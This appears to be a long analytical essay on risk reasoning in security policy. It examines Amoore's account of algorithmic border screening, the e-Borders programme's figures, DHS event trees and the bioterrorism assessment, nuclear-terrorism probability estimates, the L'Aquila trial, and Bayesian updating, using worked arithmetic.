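A rule of this kind does not require a theory of why people smuggle drugs or plant bombs. The offline team needed to believe only that certain details tend to go together, not that paying cash turns a traveller into a smuggler. Amoore regards this as an important change because officials can then act on a link that they cannot explain.

Amoore calls the resulting flag a data derivative. She takes the name from finance, where traders can buy and sell an option on a share without owning the share. In the same way, an official can act on a flag, or pass it to another agency, without seeing the fragments of data behind it. The designers told her they wanted to throw most of the data away and keep only what helped them make a decision.

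Amoore concludes that privacy rules about collecting data address the wrong problem. After a dispute with Europe over booking data, the number of fields sent to the United States fell from 34 to 19, and Canada's privacy commissioner ruled that meal choices should be removed because they could reveal a passenger's culture. Amoore thinks neither step dealt with the flag itself. She is only partly right, because removing meal choices disables every rule that uses them, although a team might find another field that reveals much the same thing. Her argument is stronger against limits on storage, because deleting a booking after the flight does nothing about a flag that officials have already acted on.

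Amoore also argues that the software works without a fixed definition of a normal traveller. The programme's deputy director told her that an anomaly would be self-evident only "on this particular day, at this particular time, in this moment". An official described a customs officer who could scan pages of bookings and see that a cash ticket with several stops between seaports was normal for a contract sailor going home. The team wanted to put that intuition into code. Each ordinary journey also helps to adjust the rules, so harmless passengers help set the standard by which officials later judge others.

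Following the philosopher Brian Massumi, Amoore says that a data derivative is not meant to predict the future. Its usefulness depends on whether officials can act while they are uncertain, not on whether the feared event happens, so mistakes do not count against it. In her example, a rule flagged one-way tickets that a third party had bought less than five days before departure. It produced clusters of false positives on routes to ski resorts, where insurance companies were flying injured holidaymakers home, so the team added the flight route to the rule. Amoore writes that false hits "can never be errors" in this system, because the team feeds them back into the rules.

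Amoore argues that by the time a flag reaches the border, the guard has nothing left to decide. The guard applies a judgement that the offline team made earlier and that the screen hides. She borrows from Jacques Derrida the idea that a person who merely applies a rule has not really made a decision. She wants critics to study the arguments the team had while writing the rules, because that is when prejudices and guesses entered them.

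### Supermarkets, casinos and sovereign power

Some of the techniques came from retail. Amoore's 2009 article *Algorithmic War*, which she drew on for the book's first chapter, describes a lunch in the summer of 1992 between Rakesh Agrawal, an IBM researcher, and a senior Marks & Spencer executive. Agrawal proposed searching the shop's sales records for items that customers bought together. By 2004 he and his colleagues were presenting the same methods as a contribution to homeland security, and IBM was about to run Semaphore. American intelligence agencies similarly acquired software that Las Vegas casinos used to find hidden relationships between customers and employees.

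People also moved between government and business. Tom Ridge resigned as US Secretary of Homeland Security in 2005 and founded a domestic security consulting firm. He also joined the board of a company that made radio tracking tags, and by 2006 he was advising the consultancy Deloitte on selling such tags to governments. According to its publisher, *The Politics of Possibility* traces how the designer of software to combat casino and insurance fraud became a resource for national security, and how the trusted traveller who submits to an iris scan became a person of interest to the state.

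Amoore thinks the state keeps its sovereign power by spreading it through consultants, software and distant checkpoints, and she rejects the conclusion that companies have taken over its decisions. These arrangements let a government keep trade and travel moving while it still claims to control its borders. Raytheon's experience gives her view some support. The contract made the company responsible for connecting hundreds of carriers to e-Borders, but Raytheon had no power to compel them, and the Home Office took over those relationships when it ended the contract.

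Amoore has good evidence that firms and methods moved from commerce into security, but it does not show that border officials used the methods to act on mere possibilities. A retail technique could just as well make an official more careful about evidence. Which effect it has depends on how somebody chooses the rules, and the original computer science is useful for understanding that choice.

### Support, confidence and the base rate

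Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, wanted to find every useful rule in a shop's sales records. Their example is that 90% of purchases that include bread and butter also include milk. They select rules by two measures:

support = transactions with both the condition and the outcome ÷ all transactions

confidence = transactions with both the condition and the outcome ÷ transactions with the condition

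If 500 of 10,000 baskets contain bread and butter, and 450 of those also contain milk, the rule linking bread and butter to milk has a support of 4.5% and a confidence of 90%. The shop sets a minimum for each measure. A program then counts combinations of items, discards those with too little support, and keeps the rules with high enough confidence. The minimum support is needed to reduce the risk of coincidence, because a rule with 100% confidence means little if it rests on two baskets.

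Confidence is a conditional probability, such as the chance that a shopper buys milk given that they buy bread and butter. It is calculated by counting past purchases, and the shop drops the rule if the counts change enough. This is ordinary probabilistic reasoning, even though it doesn't identify a cause. Insurers likewise charged young drivers more because they had more accidents, without having to settle whether inexperience or recklessness was to blame.

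The shifting norm is also easy to express as a conditional probability. Paying cash and travelling through several ports may raise the chance that a traveller is smuggling, and learning that the traveller is a sailor lowers it again. The seemingly new idea of normality is largely the practice of taking more facts into account.

Border screening differs from retail mainly because the thing sought is so rare. Imagine 1,000,000 bookings, of which 100 belong to smugglers. A rule flags 2,000 bookings and catches 4 of the smugglers:

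| | Smugglers | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 1,996 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 96 | 997,904 | 998,000 |
| All bookings | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The base rate is 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. The rule's confidence is 4 in 2,000, or 0.2%, so a flagged passenger is twenty times as likely to be a smuggler as a passenger picked at random. But 1,996 of the 2,000 flagged passengers, or 99.8%, are false positives, and the rule misses 96 of the 100 smugglers. A guard who sees only a red flag cannot tell that the person is almost certainly innocent.

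Whether 0.2% is enough depends on what the flag leads to. Suppose stopping a smuggler prevents £100,000 of harm. If questioning a passenger costs £50, including the passenger's time and the officer's, the break-even probability is 0.05% and the rule is worth using. If detention costs £2,000, the break-even probability is 2%, ten times the rule's confidence. Amoore's three examples end in detention, a search and questioning, and each would need a different level of confidence to justify it. An official who used a rule to detain people without asking how often it was right would be reasoning possibilistically, even if a statistician had designed the rule.

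### Rules without a record

Four smugglers are also very few to base a rule on. Four hits among 2,000 bookings are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.5%, and the bottom of that range only just justifies asking questions. The rule's support is 4 in 1,000,000, so a supermarket that ignored any combination rarer than one basket in a thousand would discard a combination this rare.

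More detail makes this worse. Suppose the team adds the route, the time of day and the type of ticket, and each condition halves the number of matching bookings but leaves the share of smugglers among them unchanged. The rule now applies to 250 bookings and should catch half a smuggler on average, so a year's data would often contain no hits. The deputy director's anomaly, visible only on one day and at one moment, would have almost no record to judge it by.

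The data may contain no past cases of terrorism. Agrawal's program would discard a rule about bombers that had never matched one, because both its support and its confidence would be zero. If officials keep such a rule, they must have another reason for it, such as an informant's report, a case abroad or something they have imagined.

Semaphore's rules seem to have come largely from such reasons. Vine describes Rules Based Targeting as software into which officials entered rules based on intelligence, which is nearly the reverse of a program that searches data for rules. The two kinds of rule look identical when written as "if this and this, then that". Amoore follows this form from the supermarket to the border, but counting made Agrawal's rules trustworthy, and she gives no support or confidence figures for any rule at the border. If the team did no counting, her contrast with probability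 is correct for those rules. A rule about drug smuggling, however, could have a decent record, because customs officers make seizures regularly.

Amoore is also less opposed to probability than the subtitle of her book, "Risk and Security Beyond Probability", suggests. The book's first chapter is titled "Probabilities for a World of Possibility", and in *Algorithmic War* she calls association rules "probabilistic". The political theorist Michael Dillon puts her argument more simply in an endorsement for the publisher, praising her for examining how the security state shifted its focus from probability to possibility. A more careful version is that officials use probabilities to sort travellers, but never weigh how likely an attack is when they aim to let no attacker through. E-Borders could then be probabilistic in choosing which passengers to trouble and possibilistic in deciding how many.

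### Injured skiers and the correction of errors

The ski flights suggest that the system did respond to error, although they are Amoore's best evidence that it was indifferent to it. To fix the rule, somebody had to notice a cluster of flags, find out who the passengers were, and recognise that the rule had been wrong about them. If 1,500 of the 2,000 flagged bookings in the earlier example had been injured skiers, with no smugglers among them, removing the ski routes would have left 500 bookings and the same 4 smugglers, raising the rule's confidence from 0.2% to 0.8%. An insurer would correct its premiums in much the same way if it discovered that a whole class of policyholders never made claims.

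Amoore is also right that a better rule next month does not help the holidaymaker with a broken leg whom officials have already stopped, and that the designers could count that person as useful data while suffering none of the harm. She is right, too, that the team could go on adding exceptions forever. Agrawal's shop sets a minimum confidence and drops any rule that falls below it, but Amoore reports no failure rate at which the border team would have dropped a rule. Without such a limit, false positives could lead the team to revise a rule but never to abandon it.

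Even corrections of detail depend on officials reporting what happened after each flag, and the inspectors found that officials often did not. Vine examined 33 immigration alerts from September 2012. In nine cases, all at Heathrow, staff had reported that they never met the passenger. He asked for a check and found that eight of the nine passengers had gone through passport control. Staff had given no feedback on 6 of 16 customs alerts, although Vine's inspectors obtained it in every case when they asked. These alerts came mainly from watch lists, but revising rules in light of experience would require the same reports from the same staff.

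False positives also give the team information only about people a rule has flagged. The 96 smugglers missed in the earlier example stay unknown unless somebody catches them by another method. A team could therefore make its rules more precise about one type of smuggler while learning nothing about the rest. Random searches would help show how many smugglers the rules were missing, although with a base rate of 0.01% it would take about 10,000 searches to find one.

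### What reached the border guard

Hardly any guards at the airports Vine visited worked as Amoore describes, reading a decision off a screen. The National Audit Office found in 2015 that staff at passport control had no access to Semaphore. They checked passports by hand against lists from the targeting centre, which sent its alerts by email. Managers sometimes handed out the details on slips of paper, and an airport security officer once found one and returned it.

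Before an alert went out, an operator at the targeting centre had to decide that it was worth sending. In September 2012 the watch lists and other checks produced these figures:

| Stage | Number | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger records received | 14,977,869 | 100% |
| Matches by the software | 249,215 | 1.7% |
| Matches that operators recorded as hits | 33,971 | 0.23% |
| Alerts to police or border staff | 6,048 | 0.04% |

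Operators rejected about 86% of matches, usually because the passenger was not the person on the list. They recorded the rest as hits but sent alerts for only 18% of those. Guidance left the decision to operators, who were to draw on their training and experience. From April to September 2012, police operators sent alerts for 48% of their hits and Border Force operators for 4%. Part of that gap arose because the software kept no record of rejected matches for managers to review, so staff had to record doubtful cases as hits before dismissing them. Old and irrelevant database entries account for some of the rest.

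At Heathrow's Terminal 5, managers withheld over 90% of routine immigration alerts from passport control officers because the Warnings Index would identify the passengers anyway. Officers at Gatwick said they heard about every alert, while at Luton, whether they did depended on the team leader. The targeting centre also produced more matches with records of smuggling and customs searches than anyone could read. Between April 2012 and January 2013, its staff deleted 649,331 of 895,014 such matches (73%) without looking at them.

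Amoore was reporting what designers in 2009 said they were building, and the finished e-Borders system would have sent alerts to the border automatically. But she mistakenly treated their description as an account of how the border worked. The discretion that Vine found gave travellers little protection. Operators judged them from the same data, passengers had no chance to explain themselves at that stage, and whether they were stopped could depend on which manager was on shift.

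Her description is a much better fit for the people whom officials barred from travelling. Between August 2014 and July 2015, the Home Office used its powers over carriers to keep 355 people from reaching Britain. Such a person learns of the decision at a foreign airport, after officials have made it. But when Vine examined an earlier version of the scheme, officials were adding names to a no-fly list by hand, so each decision was about a known individual and didn't require a rule to infer danger from a cash payment or a seat.

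### What the rules found and what the programme cost

Most of e-Borders' measurable success came from looking for known people. Between January and September 2012 it led to 2,200 arrests of wanted suspects, some of them for murder and rape. That rate would produce about 2,900 arrests in a year, which is substantial but well short of the 8,200 that the Home Office had forecast from the pilot. Although watch lists seem to have produced most of the British programme's results, Amoore complains that the pursuit of unknown threats leads officials to neglect such lists. She writes that after a man tried to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, people blamed a failure to make connections in booking data, although a watch list already contained his name.

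One reason is that the rules had little booking data to use. By March 2013 only 11 carriers were supplying it to e-Borders, for 16.2 million passenger movements a year. According to Vine, passport data covered 142 million movements, or 65% of the total, which implies that the software could apply rules based on booking data to only about 7% of journeys. Border Force also had teams who read bookings directly in the systems of around 40 carriers, and their work led to the seizure of 700kg of the most dangerous class of drugs in 2011/12.

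Where officials did use the automated rules, the results look respectable. From April to December 2012, the rules led to 26 interceptions and to seizures worth over £16 million. In a separate count for the same months, alerts from e-Borders as a whole were credited with only about £3 million, nearly all of it from a single seizure of 10kg of drugs. During the 2012 Olympics, police ran a counter-terrorism profile at three airports. It matched 27 people, and Special Branch officers met 19 of them on arrival. Officials told Vine that this kind of targeting had been very successful.

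These figures are hard to interpret. Calculating the confidence of the smuggling rules requires the number of passengers they flagged as well as the 26 interceptions, which would be an excellent result from 100 flagged passengers but a poor one from 100,000. The number of matches is known for the Olympic profile, but an interception shows only that an officer met the passenger, and Vine does not report that any of the 19 was planning an attack. Attackers are so rare that even a good profile would usually find none, so finding none would not prove the profile useless, and its success could not be judged by counting interceptions.

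Customs alerts based on smuggling records did have a success rate, with fewer than 3% leading to a seizure. Port staff objected that they had to act on these alerts, while leads from Border Force's own targeting teams succeeded more often. They wanted the alerts put in a lower category that would let managers decide. Vine agreed that the success rate did not always appear to justify mandatory action. Staff and Vine were both using a probability to challenge the requirement to act, though the instructions had not yet changed when he reported.

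The National Audit Office found much less of this reasoning behind the programme as a whole. The business case set £884 million of costs to government against £314 million of financial benefits, so national security had to justify the remaining £570 million. If an attack would cost £10 billion (an invented figure), e-Borders would have had to reduce the chance of one by 5.7 percentage points over its life to break even. Limits on data sharing then made it impossible to save the £181 million expected from stopping benefit payments to people living abroad. On the same assumption, the necessary reduction rises to about 7.5 points. Security benefits are hard to quantify, as the auditors acknowledge, but even a rough calculation like this would have shown how large a reduction in risk ministers were asking the public to believe in.

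In 2006 the Home Office claimed that supporting e-Borders would cost carriers less than £5 million a year, but by 2009 the carriers put the cost at about £100 million. By March 2015 the government had spent at least £830 million on e-Borders and its successors, including £150 million to settle its dispute with Raytheon and £35 million in legal costs. The government had gained some valuable capabilities, but the auditors found little information on how effective they were and concluded that the programme had not achieved value for money.

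The Home Office kept going, and in July 2015 it expected to spend another £275 million by March 2019. Ten of the thirteen official reviews since 2007 had rated the programme, or the part they examined, at serious risk of failure. Amoore's theory could explain this, because it implies that disappointing figures are never enough to end a project meant to stop an attack that somebody can imagine. The auditors cite the 2005 bombings and the approaching Olympics as reasons officials felt they had to be so ambitious. But governments often persist with failing computer projects that have nothing to do with terrorism, so the persistence alone is weak evidence for her view.

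## Official probabilities for terrorist attacks that have no record

Officials who plan for an anthrax or nuclear attack have very few past cases to count, unlike customs officers, who can compare a rule about smugglers with past seizures. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has still assigned probabilities to such attacks. Most of these probabilities came from experts' judgement, and analysts still dispute their value.

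### The event tree

In a glossary for its risk analysts, DHS (2010) explains the event tree, a diagram that begins with one event and branches into everything that could follow from it. Engineers use such trees to estimate how a nuclear reactor might fail. The department's example begins with an attempted terrorist attack. The guards fail to stop it with probability 0.1, and the security equipment then fails with probability 0.3. The chance that the attack gets past both is:

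0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%

The 3% assumes that somebody attempts an attack, and the tree doesn't include the probability of that attempt. In its entry on fault trees, which start from a bad outcome and work back to its causes, DHS assumes a 5% chance of an attempt. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.15%. DHS also assumes a 20% chance of a natural disaster, which brings the total chance of damage to about 20.12%. It chose these figures only to illustrate the method.

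Confusing 3% with 0.15% could lead an official to buy an upgrade that isn't worth its price. Suppose a successful attack would cost $100 million, and the upgrade would halve the equipment's 3% failure rate. With a 5% chance of an attempt, the upgrade lowers the chance of a successful attack by 0.075 percentage points, which is worth $75,000. An official who took 3% for the overall chance of a successful attack would value the upgrade at $1.5 million, and so would buy it at a price of $500,000.

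DHS also treats the two defences as independent, meaning the equipment is equally likely to fail whether or not the guards do. A real attacker might wait until neither was working. If the guards fail 10% of the time and the equipment fails in 90% of those cases, an attempt succeeds 9% of the time.

DHS concedes that past frequencies generally cannot give a precise probability for a catastrophic terrorist attack, and says that analysts can use subjective probabilities instead. It also defines break-even analysis, which, at least on paper, could lead officials to reject a measure if an attack is unlikely enough. In its example, officials reject a security policy because it would have to make an attack a hundred times less likely to justify its cost.

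### How calculation absorbs imagination

In *Security and the Incalculable* (2014), Amoore uses the same event tree to argue that calculation absorbs imagination and conjecture. Other scholars had described them as replacing calculation, in a simple shift from probability to possibility. The commission that investigated the September 2001 attacks had asked for a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and mathematics provided one. An analyst imagines how an attack might unfold, draws each step as a branch and gives each branch a number.

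Amoore takes the terms intuition and ingenuity from the mathematician Alan Turing, who divided mathematical reasoning into the two. Intuition is making a judgement without conscious steps, and ingenuity is arranging propositions so that the judgement is less open to criticism. In security, the intuition is an analyst's hunch that certain facts go together, and the ingenuity is the software rule that repeats the hunch. Officials receive the rule, like a data derivative, without the doubts that accompanied the hunch.

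Amoore thinks the politics of the event tree lies in how the calculation joins things with "if", "and" and "then", and that complaining that the 3% is arbitrary misses this. For example, if a traveller has been refused a visa, and a listed credit card paid for the ticket, then the traveller is a risk. Analysts can add or remove branches and enter any numbers, and the procedure will still produce an answer. They can also treat a doubtful item, such as a Twitter post, as more reliable because it is close to a well-sourced one.

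Amoore is right that the procedure accepts any number, but a different number can still change what officials do. In the equipment upgrade example, the arithmetic works with either 3% or 0.15%, but only one of them justifies the purchase. Amoore asks what "a 3% chance of attack" means, but the figure is the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. Someone who attends only to the "if" and "then" can easily miss a twentyfold difference like this.

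Amoore cites the more than 70 "fusion centres" that DHS supported to share and analyse intelligence as evidence that officials do not care about accuracy. In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee reported that much of the centres' output was shoddy or useless, and that in two years of investigation it had found no data-led alert relating to a terrorist threat. Amoore contrasts this with the homeland security secretary's promise to expand the centres' work, but that promise dates from February 2012, before the report, so it cannot show how the department responded to the criticism.

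Amoore also draws on Turing's proof that no general procedure can determine whether a given formula is provable. She suggests that designers of security software forget that some problems have no decision procedure. The analogy is loose, because anyone can write a rule for deciding which passengers to stop. The difficulty is finding evidence that the rule is right, which is not the problem Turing studied.

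Amoore's historical point is stronger. Following the historian Lorraine Daston, she notes that early probability theory combined the mathematics of chance with experience and belief, so officials who put their beliefs into a formula were returning to an old use of probability. If she is right, the change after 2001 was that officials no longer treated the lack of a record as a reason to withhold a probability.

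### The L'Aquila trial

Amoore opens with the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy. On 31 March, after months of tremors, a panel of scientists met in the city and stated that minor shocks do not raise the risk of a major one. Six days later the earthquake killed 309 people. In October 2012 a court convicted six scientists and one government official of manslaughter and sentenced them to six years in prison. The prosecutor accepted that nobody can predict earthquakes. On Amoore's reading, the court punished the scientists for failing to combine their data with other facts, such as the fragility of old buildings, and so created a responsibility "to calculate the incalculable".

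The appeals undermine that reading. In November 2014, an appeals court cleared the six scientists and reduced the official's sentence to two years, according to Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk*. Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals a year later. It also upheld the conviction of the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

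Lucy Jones of the US Geological Survey told Physics World that this was an appropriate outcome. In her view, the scientists' analysis had been technically correct, while De Bernardinis had publicly played down the risk. Rosen (2014) adds that evidence from a wiretap suggested De Bernardinis's superior had called the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public.

Only the man who had reassured people therefore remained convicted, and no one went to prison for failing to calculate the risk. False reassurance is also a mistake under ordinary probabilistic reasoning, because being unable to forecast an earthquake is no reason to think one won't happen. Giulio Selvaggi, one of the acquitted scientists, said that researchers had warned the authorities since at least 1985 that L'Aquila was prone to earthquakes. He complained that interest in assessing risk almost in real time had distracted attention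 from the long neglect of the city's buildings. A long-run rate of earthquakes is enough to justify strengthening a building, even if nobody can say when the next one will come.

### The bioterrorism assessment of 2006

In 2004 a presidential directive required DHS to assess the threat of biological weapons regularly. The department completed its first assessment in 2006 and asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to review it. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, published in 2008, sets out the method in detail:

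1. Analysts drew an event tree with 17 stages. It started with how often terrorists would attempt an attack and ran through their choice of target, biological agent, production and transport to whether anybody would detect the release.
2. Experts, most of them from the contractor Battelle, gave a probability for each branch and a range of uncertainty around it.
3. For each of 28 agents, a computer generated 500 versions of the tree from those ranges and combined the probability of each path with an estimate of the deaths.
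4. Analysts divided each agent's expected deaths by the total for all 28, so that the results added up to 1, and ranked the agents.

The tree for one agent contained 192,928 scenarios. If a particular agent were used, a typical scenario might have a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and involve tens of thousands of deaths. The reviewers wanted DHS to show the probability of each agent's use beside its risk. The three agents most likely to be used accounted for 80% of the probability of use, so the ranking depended heavily on a few opinions that readers could not easily find.

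Some of the mistakes were mathematical, so outsiders could find them without any record of attacks. One formula estimated how many attacks a group would carry out before somebody stopped it. If the first attack succeeds and each later one has a 90% chance of evading the authorities, the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10. The department's formula gave 1.25, and Battelle's replacement, offered after the reviewers objected, gave 91.

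The last step, normalisation, did more damage to the assessment's usefulness. DHS's 2010 glossary gives an example in which three agents have expected deaths of 10,000, 7,000 and 3,000. Dividing by the total of 20,000 turns these into 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. If better detectors cut expected deaths from every agent to a third, these shares would stay the same. The National Academies made this objection to the 2006 assessment, and also complained that DHS had not disclosed the total it divided by.

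Without that total, nobody could work out the expected loss or compare it with the price of a vaccine or a detector, so the assessment could not support a probabilistic spending decision. A minister could use its thousands of probabilities to see which agent to worry about most, but not to decide whether to spend $10 million or $10 billion on it.

In a May 2008 letter that DHS (2008) attached to its reply, outside analysts wrote that the reviewers had concluded that the government should discard the assessment. DHS raised several concerns about the review but publicly promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later updates, which it planned every two years.

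### Whether an adaptive attacker can have a probability

The reviewers objected mainly that terrorists respond to what their opponents do, while the probabilities in the assessment stayed fixed. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the estimated chance that terrorists would choose it would not change. DHS had asked experts to supply these probabilities at the start. The National Academies wanted analysts instead to model attackers as intelligent people pursuing goals, and to derive the probabilities from the model.

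Attackers do adapt to security measures. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) cites research showing that airport metal detectors reduced hijackings. Terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations instead, and about as many civilians died.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defend the use of experts' probabilities. They were not neutral, since two of them had polled risk analysts on the dispute and DHS attached the results to its reply. They argue that every probability depends on what people know and on the conditions at the time. Analysts can estimate the chance of an attack under present defences, then revise it when the defences change. They add that nobody can be sure whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so it may be best to show officials the original and revised estimates together.

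An invented example shows how this would work. An attack on a station would kill 30 people on average, and an attack on an airport would kill 25. Experts think there is an 80% chance that an attacker would choose the station, so the expected toll of an attack is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 25, or 29. New guards would halve the toll at the station to 15. The benefit depends on how the attacker responds:

| Attacker's response to the guards | Expected deaths | Lives saved |
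|---|---|---|
| Still has an 80% chance of choosing the station | 17 | 12 |
| Always chooses the airport | 25 | 4 |
| Even chance of either response | 21 | 8 |

An analyst who ignores adaptation would overstate the benefit threefold if the attacker switched. The analyst can correct this serious error by assigning a probability to the switch. Analysts can therefore still use probabilities when attackers adapt, but those probabilities must vary with the defences.

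The reviewers' models still need experts to judge what the attackers want, what they know and how well each weapon would work. The models also assume that attackers pick whatever serves their goals best, which the National Academies acknowledge gives a conservative estimate. In the example, before the guards arrived, the attacker would always choose the station, and the expected toll would be 30. This assumption leans towards worst-case thinking, although the result still changes with the evidence about weapons or defences.

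Ezell and colleagues somewhat exaggerate the disagreement when they say the reviewers found probabilities of terrorism unsuitable. *On the Quantification of Uncertainty and Enhancing Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Singpurwalla, 2008), an appendix to the same review, recommends subjective probabilities for terrorism because the events are not repeatable. Singpurwalla expects analysts to keep revising these probabilities, and proposes trees in which attacker and defender take turns. He also rejects Zadeh's possibility theory for this purpose because it provides no rule for calculating risk. The remaining dispute is whether experts should estimate a terrorist's choice directly or infer it from estimates of the terrorist's goals.

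Ezell and colleagues argue persuasively against giving up numbers altogether, because officials would use vague words instead. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but State Department readers had assumed the chance was much lower. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Using a number would have revealed the disagreement, though it would not have made the forecast more accurate.

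The same defenders admit that experts find it very hard to give an absolute probability of attack. Experts can more easily rank attacks, for example by judging that terrorists are more likely to use stolen medical material in a "dirty bomb" than to build a nuclear weapon. Officials can use such a ranking to divide a fixed budget but, as with the normalised results of 2006, they cannot use it to decide how large the budget should be.

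### Estimates of nuclear terrorism

Robert Downes and Christopher Hobbs of King's College London report estimates of the absolute annual probability of nuclear terrorism that range from one in three billion, by the political scientist John Mueller, to more than one in two, by Graham Allison of Harvard. These two estimates are less comparable than they appear. Allison's forecast in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) covered the following decade, which works out at about 7% a year. Mueller calculated the chance that a terrorist group would overcome 20 obstacles in a row, with a one-in-three chance at each. His figure, like the 3% in the DHS event tree, is conditional on an attempt.

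When an attack requires a long chain of steps, experts who disagree moderately about the probability of each step will also disagree enormously about the probability of the whole attack. With 20 obstacles, a one-in-three chance of overcoming each gives overall odds of about one in 3.5 billion. A one-in-two chance at each gives about one in a million, and a 90% chance gives 12%.

Downes and Hobbs focus most on a 2006 model by Matthew Bunn, also of Harvard, which gave a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism within ten years, or about 3.4% a year. Bunn put the chance that a terrorist group would seek nuclear material on the black market at about 30%, and the chance that an attempt would succeed at 20%. His evidence was two cases, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and both had failed. Two failures are compatible with success rates up to about 78%, so they hardly constrain the estimate.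 Bunn acknowledged the limitation and invited readers who disagreed to substitute their own numbers.

Downes and Hobbs call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", the risk scholar John Adams's term for dangers with too little data to support a meaningful probability. This is close to what Frank Knight called uncertainty. Their typical example of a virtual risk is an invasion by hostile aliens. That comparison goes too far, since investigators have documented thefts of nuclear material and real attempts to obtain a bomb, as Downes and Hobbs recognise.

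Downes and Hobbs say that such estimates appear in the press, in academic work and in testimony to government, and that they influence decisions at the highest levels. They cite three press articles as evidence, one of them by Allison. The articles show that the numbers circulated widely, but not that they influenced decisions, since a politician might quote a frightening percentage to support a policy already chosen. Governments spent billions of dollars on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016, but Downes and Hobbs do not identify any of this spending that a lower estimate would have stopped.

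The estimated probability of an attack should affect whether an expensive programme is funded. Suppose a nuclear attack would cost $1 trillion, and a programme costing $1 billion a year would reduce the chance of one by a tenth. The programme would break even if the probability of an attack were 1% a year. It is worth funding on Bunn's or Allison's figures, but on Mueller's it would be a waste even if a hundred groups attempted an attack every year.

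Downes and Hobbs recommend using models to organise discussion and find where experts disagree, without treating the final probability as a forecast. They also recommend consulting groups of experts instead of individuals, building separate models for different parts of the problem, such as the black market, and allowing for terrorists' reactions to new defences. This is sensible advice for research. Bunn's model, for instance, drew attention to nuclear material security as the area where policy could do most good, which someone can accept even if they don't accept his estimate of 29%.

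It is less helpful to a government deciding whether to pay for the $1 billion programme. Officials who refuse to estimate the chance of an attack still have to choose, and if they buy the programme after weighing its cost against these losses, they are acting as though the chance were at least 1% a year.

### Silver's September 11 calculation

Defenders of subjective probability can also reply that a poor first estimate matters less if people revise it properly using Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. The forecaster Nate Silver, whom Amoore quotes at length, illustrated the theorem with the attacks of 11 September 2001.

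Silver supposed that, on waking that morning, most people would have given a 0.005% chance, or 1 in 20,000, to terrorists crashing planes into Manhattan buildings. He then estimated the chance of an accidental crash from the record. There had been two in 25,000 days of flying over Manhattan, or 1 in 12,500 per day, which is 0.008%. When the first plane hit the World Trade Center, the chance that it was an attack became:

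0.00005 ÷ (0.00005 + 0.00008 × 0.99995) = 38%

Using 38% as the new starting point and repeating the calculation for the second plane gives 99.99%.

The calculation relies on several assumptions. The first estimate of 0.005% is a guess. The 38% also requires that a crash was certain if terrorists were attacking, although a hijacking might have failed. The accident rate comes from only two cases, and the second step treats another accident on the same morning as no likelier than on any other day. A fault in air traffic control could have caused both crashes. The result is still fairly robust, as other starting guesses show:

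| Chance of an attack before the first crash | After the first crash | After the second crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 93% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 38% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.2% | 99.4% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001% | 14% |

People whose first estimates of the chance of an attack differed by a factor of a thousand would have nearly agreed after the second plane hit. Only someone who had thought an attack almost impossible would still have thought an accident more likely. Amoore presents the calculation as part of a new enthusiasm for combining possibilities, but its result also depends on the probabilities. If accidental crashes happened every week, the "if" and "then" would be the same, but the second plane would have been very weak evidence of an attack.

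But Silver's example is much easier than DHS's problem, because it is about explaining something that had just happened, and strong evidence arrived within minutes. Officials deciding whether to prepare for a nuclear attack have to act before one has happened, so their first guess largely determines their final estimate. The same problem affects people's stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe.

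Years without an attack are evidence that the risk is low, but they change the estimate slowly. Suppose someone in 2004 thought that Allison, who put the chance of a nuclear attack at 50% over ten years, and Mueller, who put it at practically zero, were equally likely to be right. After ten years without an attack, that person should still have given Allison a one-in-three chance of being right. Allison could also reply that his warning had helped to prevent an attack. He had said that one was likely if governments stayed on their current path, and they then spent billions of dollars on nuclear security.

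## Machine learning in passenger screening and the European court ruling of 2022

Airlines record millions of journeys every year, whereas there is no useful record of nuclear attacks. Britain's e-Borders team wrote its own screening rules, but software can replace that work by searching airline records for whatever past smugglers had in common. In *The deep border*, Amoore (2021) argues that such software changes what a border is and produces suspects whom no official has described. Seven months later, the EU's highest court ruled that police may not use self-learning systems to assess air passengers' bookings.

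### How a learned classifier differs from a written rule

People choose the conditions of a written rule in advance, as the e-Borders team did, and anyone with access to the rule can see why it flagged a particular person.

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. A learned classifier works out how to sort them from past cases, such as bookings for which officers recorded whether they found drugs. One of the simplest kinds, logistic regression, starts with the odds for a typical traveller and multiplies them by a factor for each detail of the booking. Suppose the odds that a typical traveller is smuggling are 1 to 10,000, and the program has learned these factors:

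| Detail of the booking | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|
| Paid in cash | × 5 |
| Booked less than five days ahead | × 3 |
| Route through several seaports | × 4 |
| Ticket bought under a sailor's contract | ÷ 10 |

A traveller with the first three details has odds of 60 to 10,000, or about 0.6%. If the traveller is also a contract sailor, the chance falls to about 0.06%. A written rule could include the same four details, but it would give a yes or no, while the classifier gives each traveller a score.

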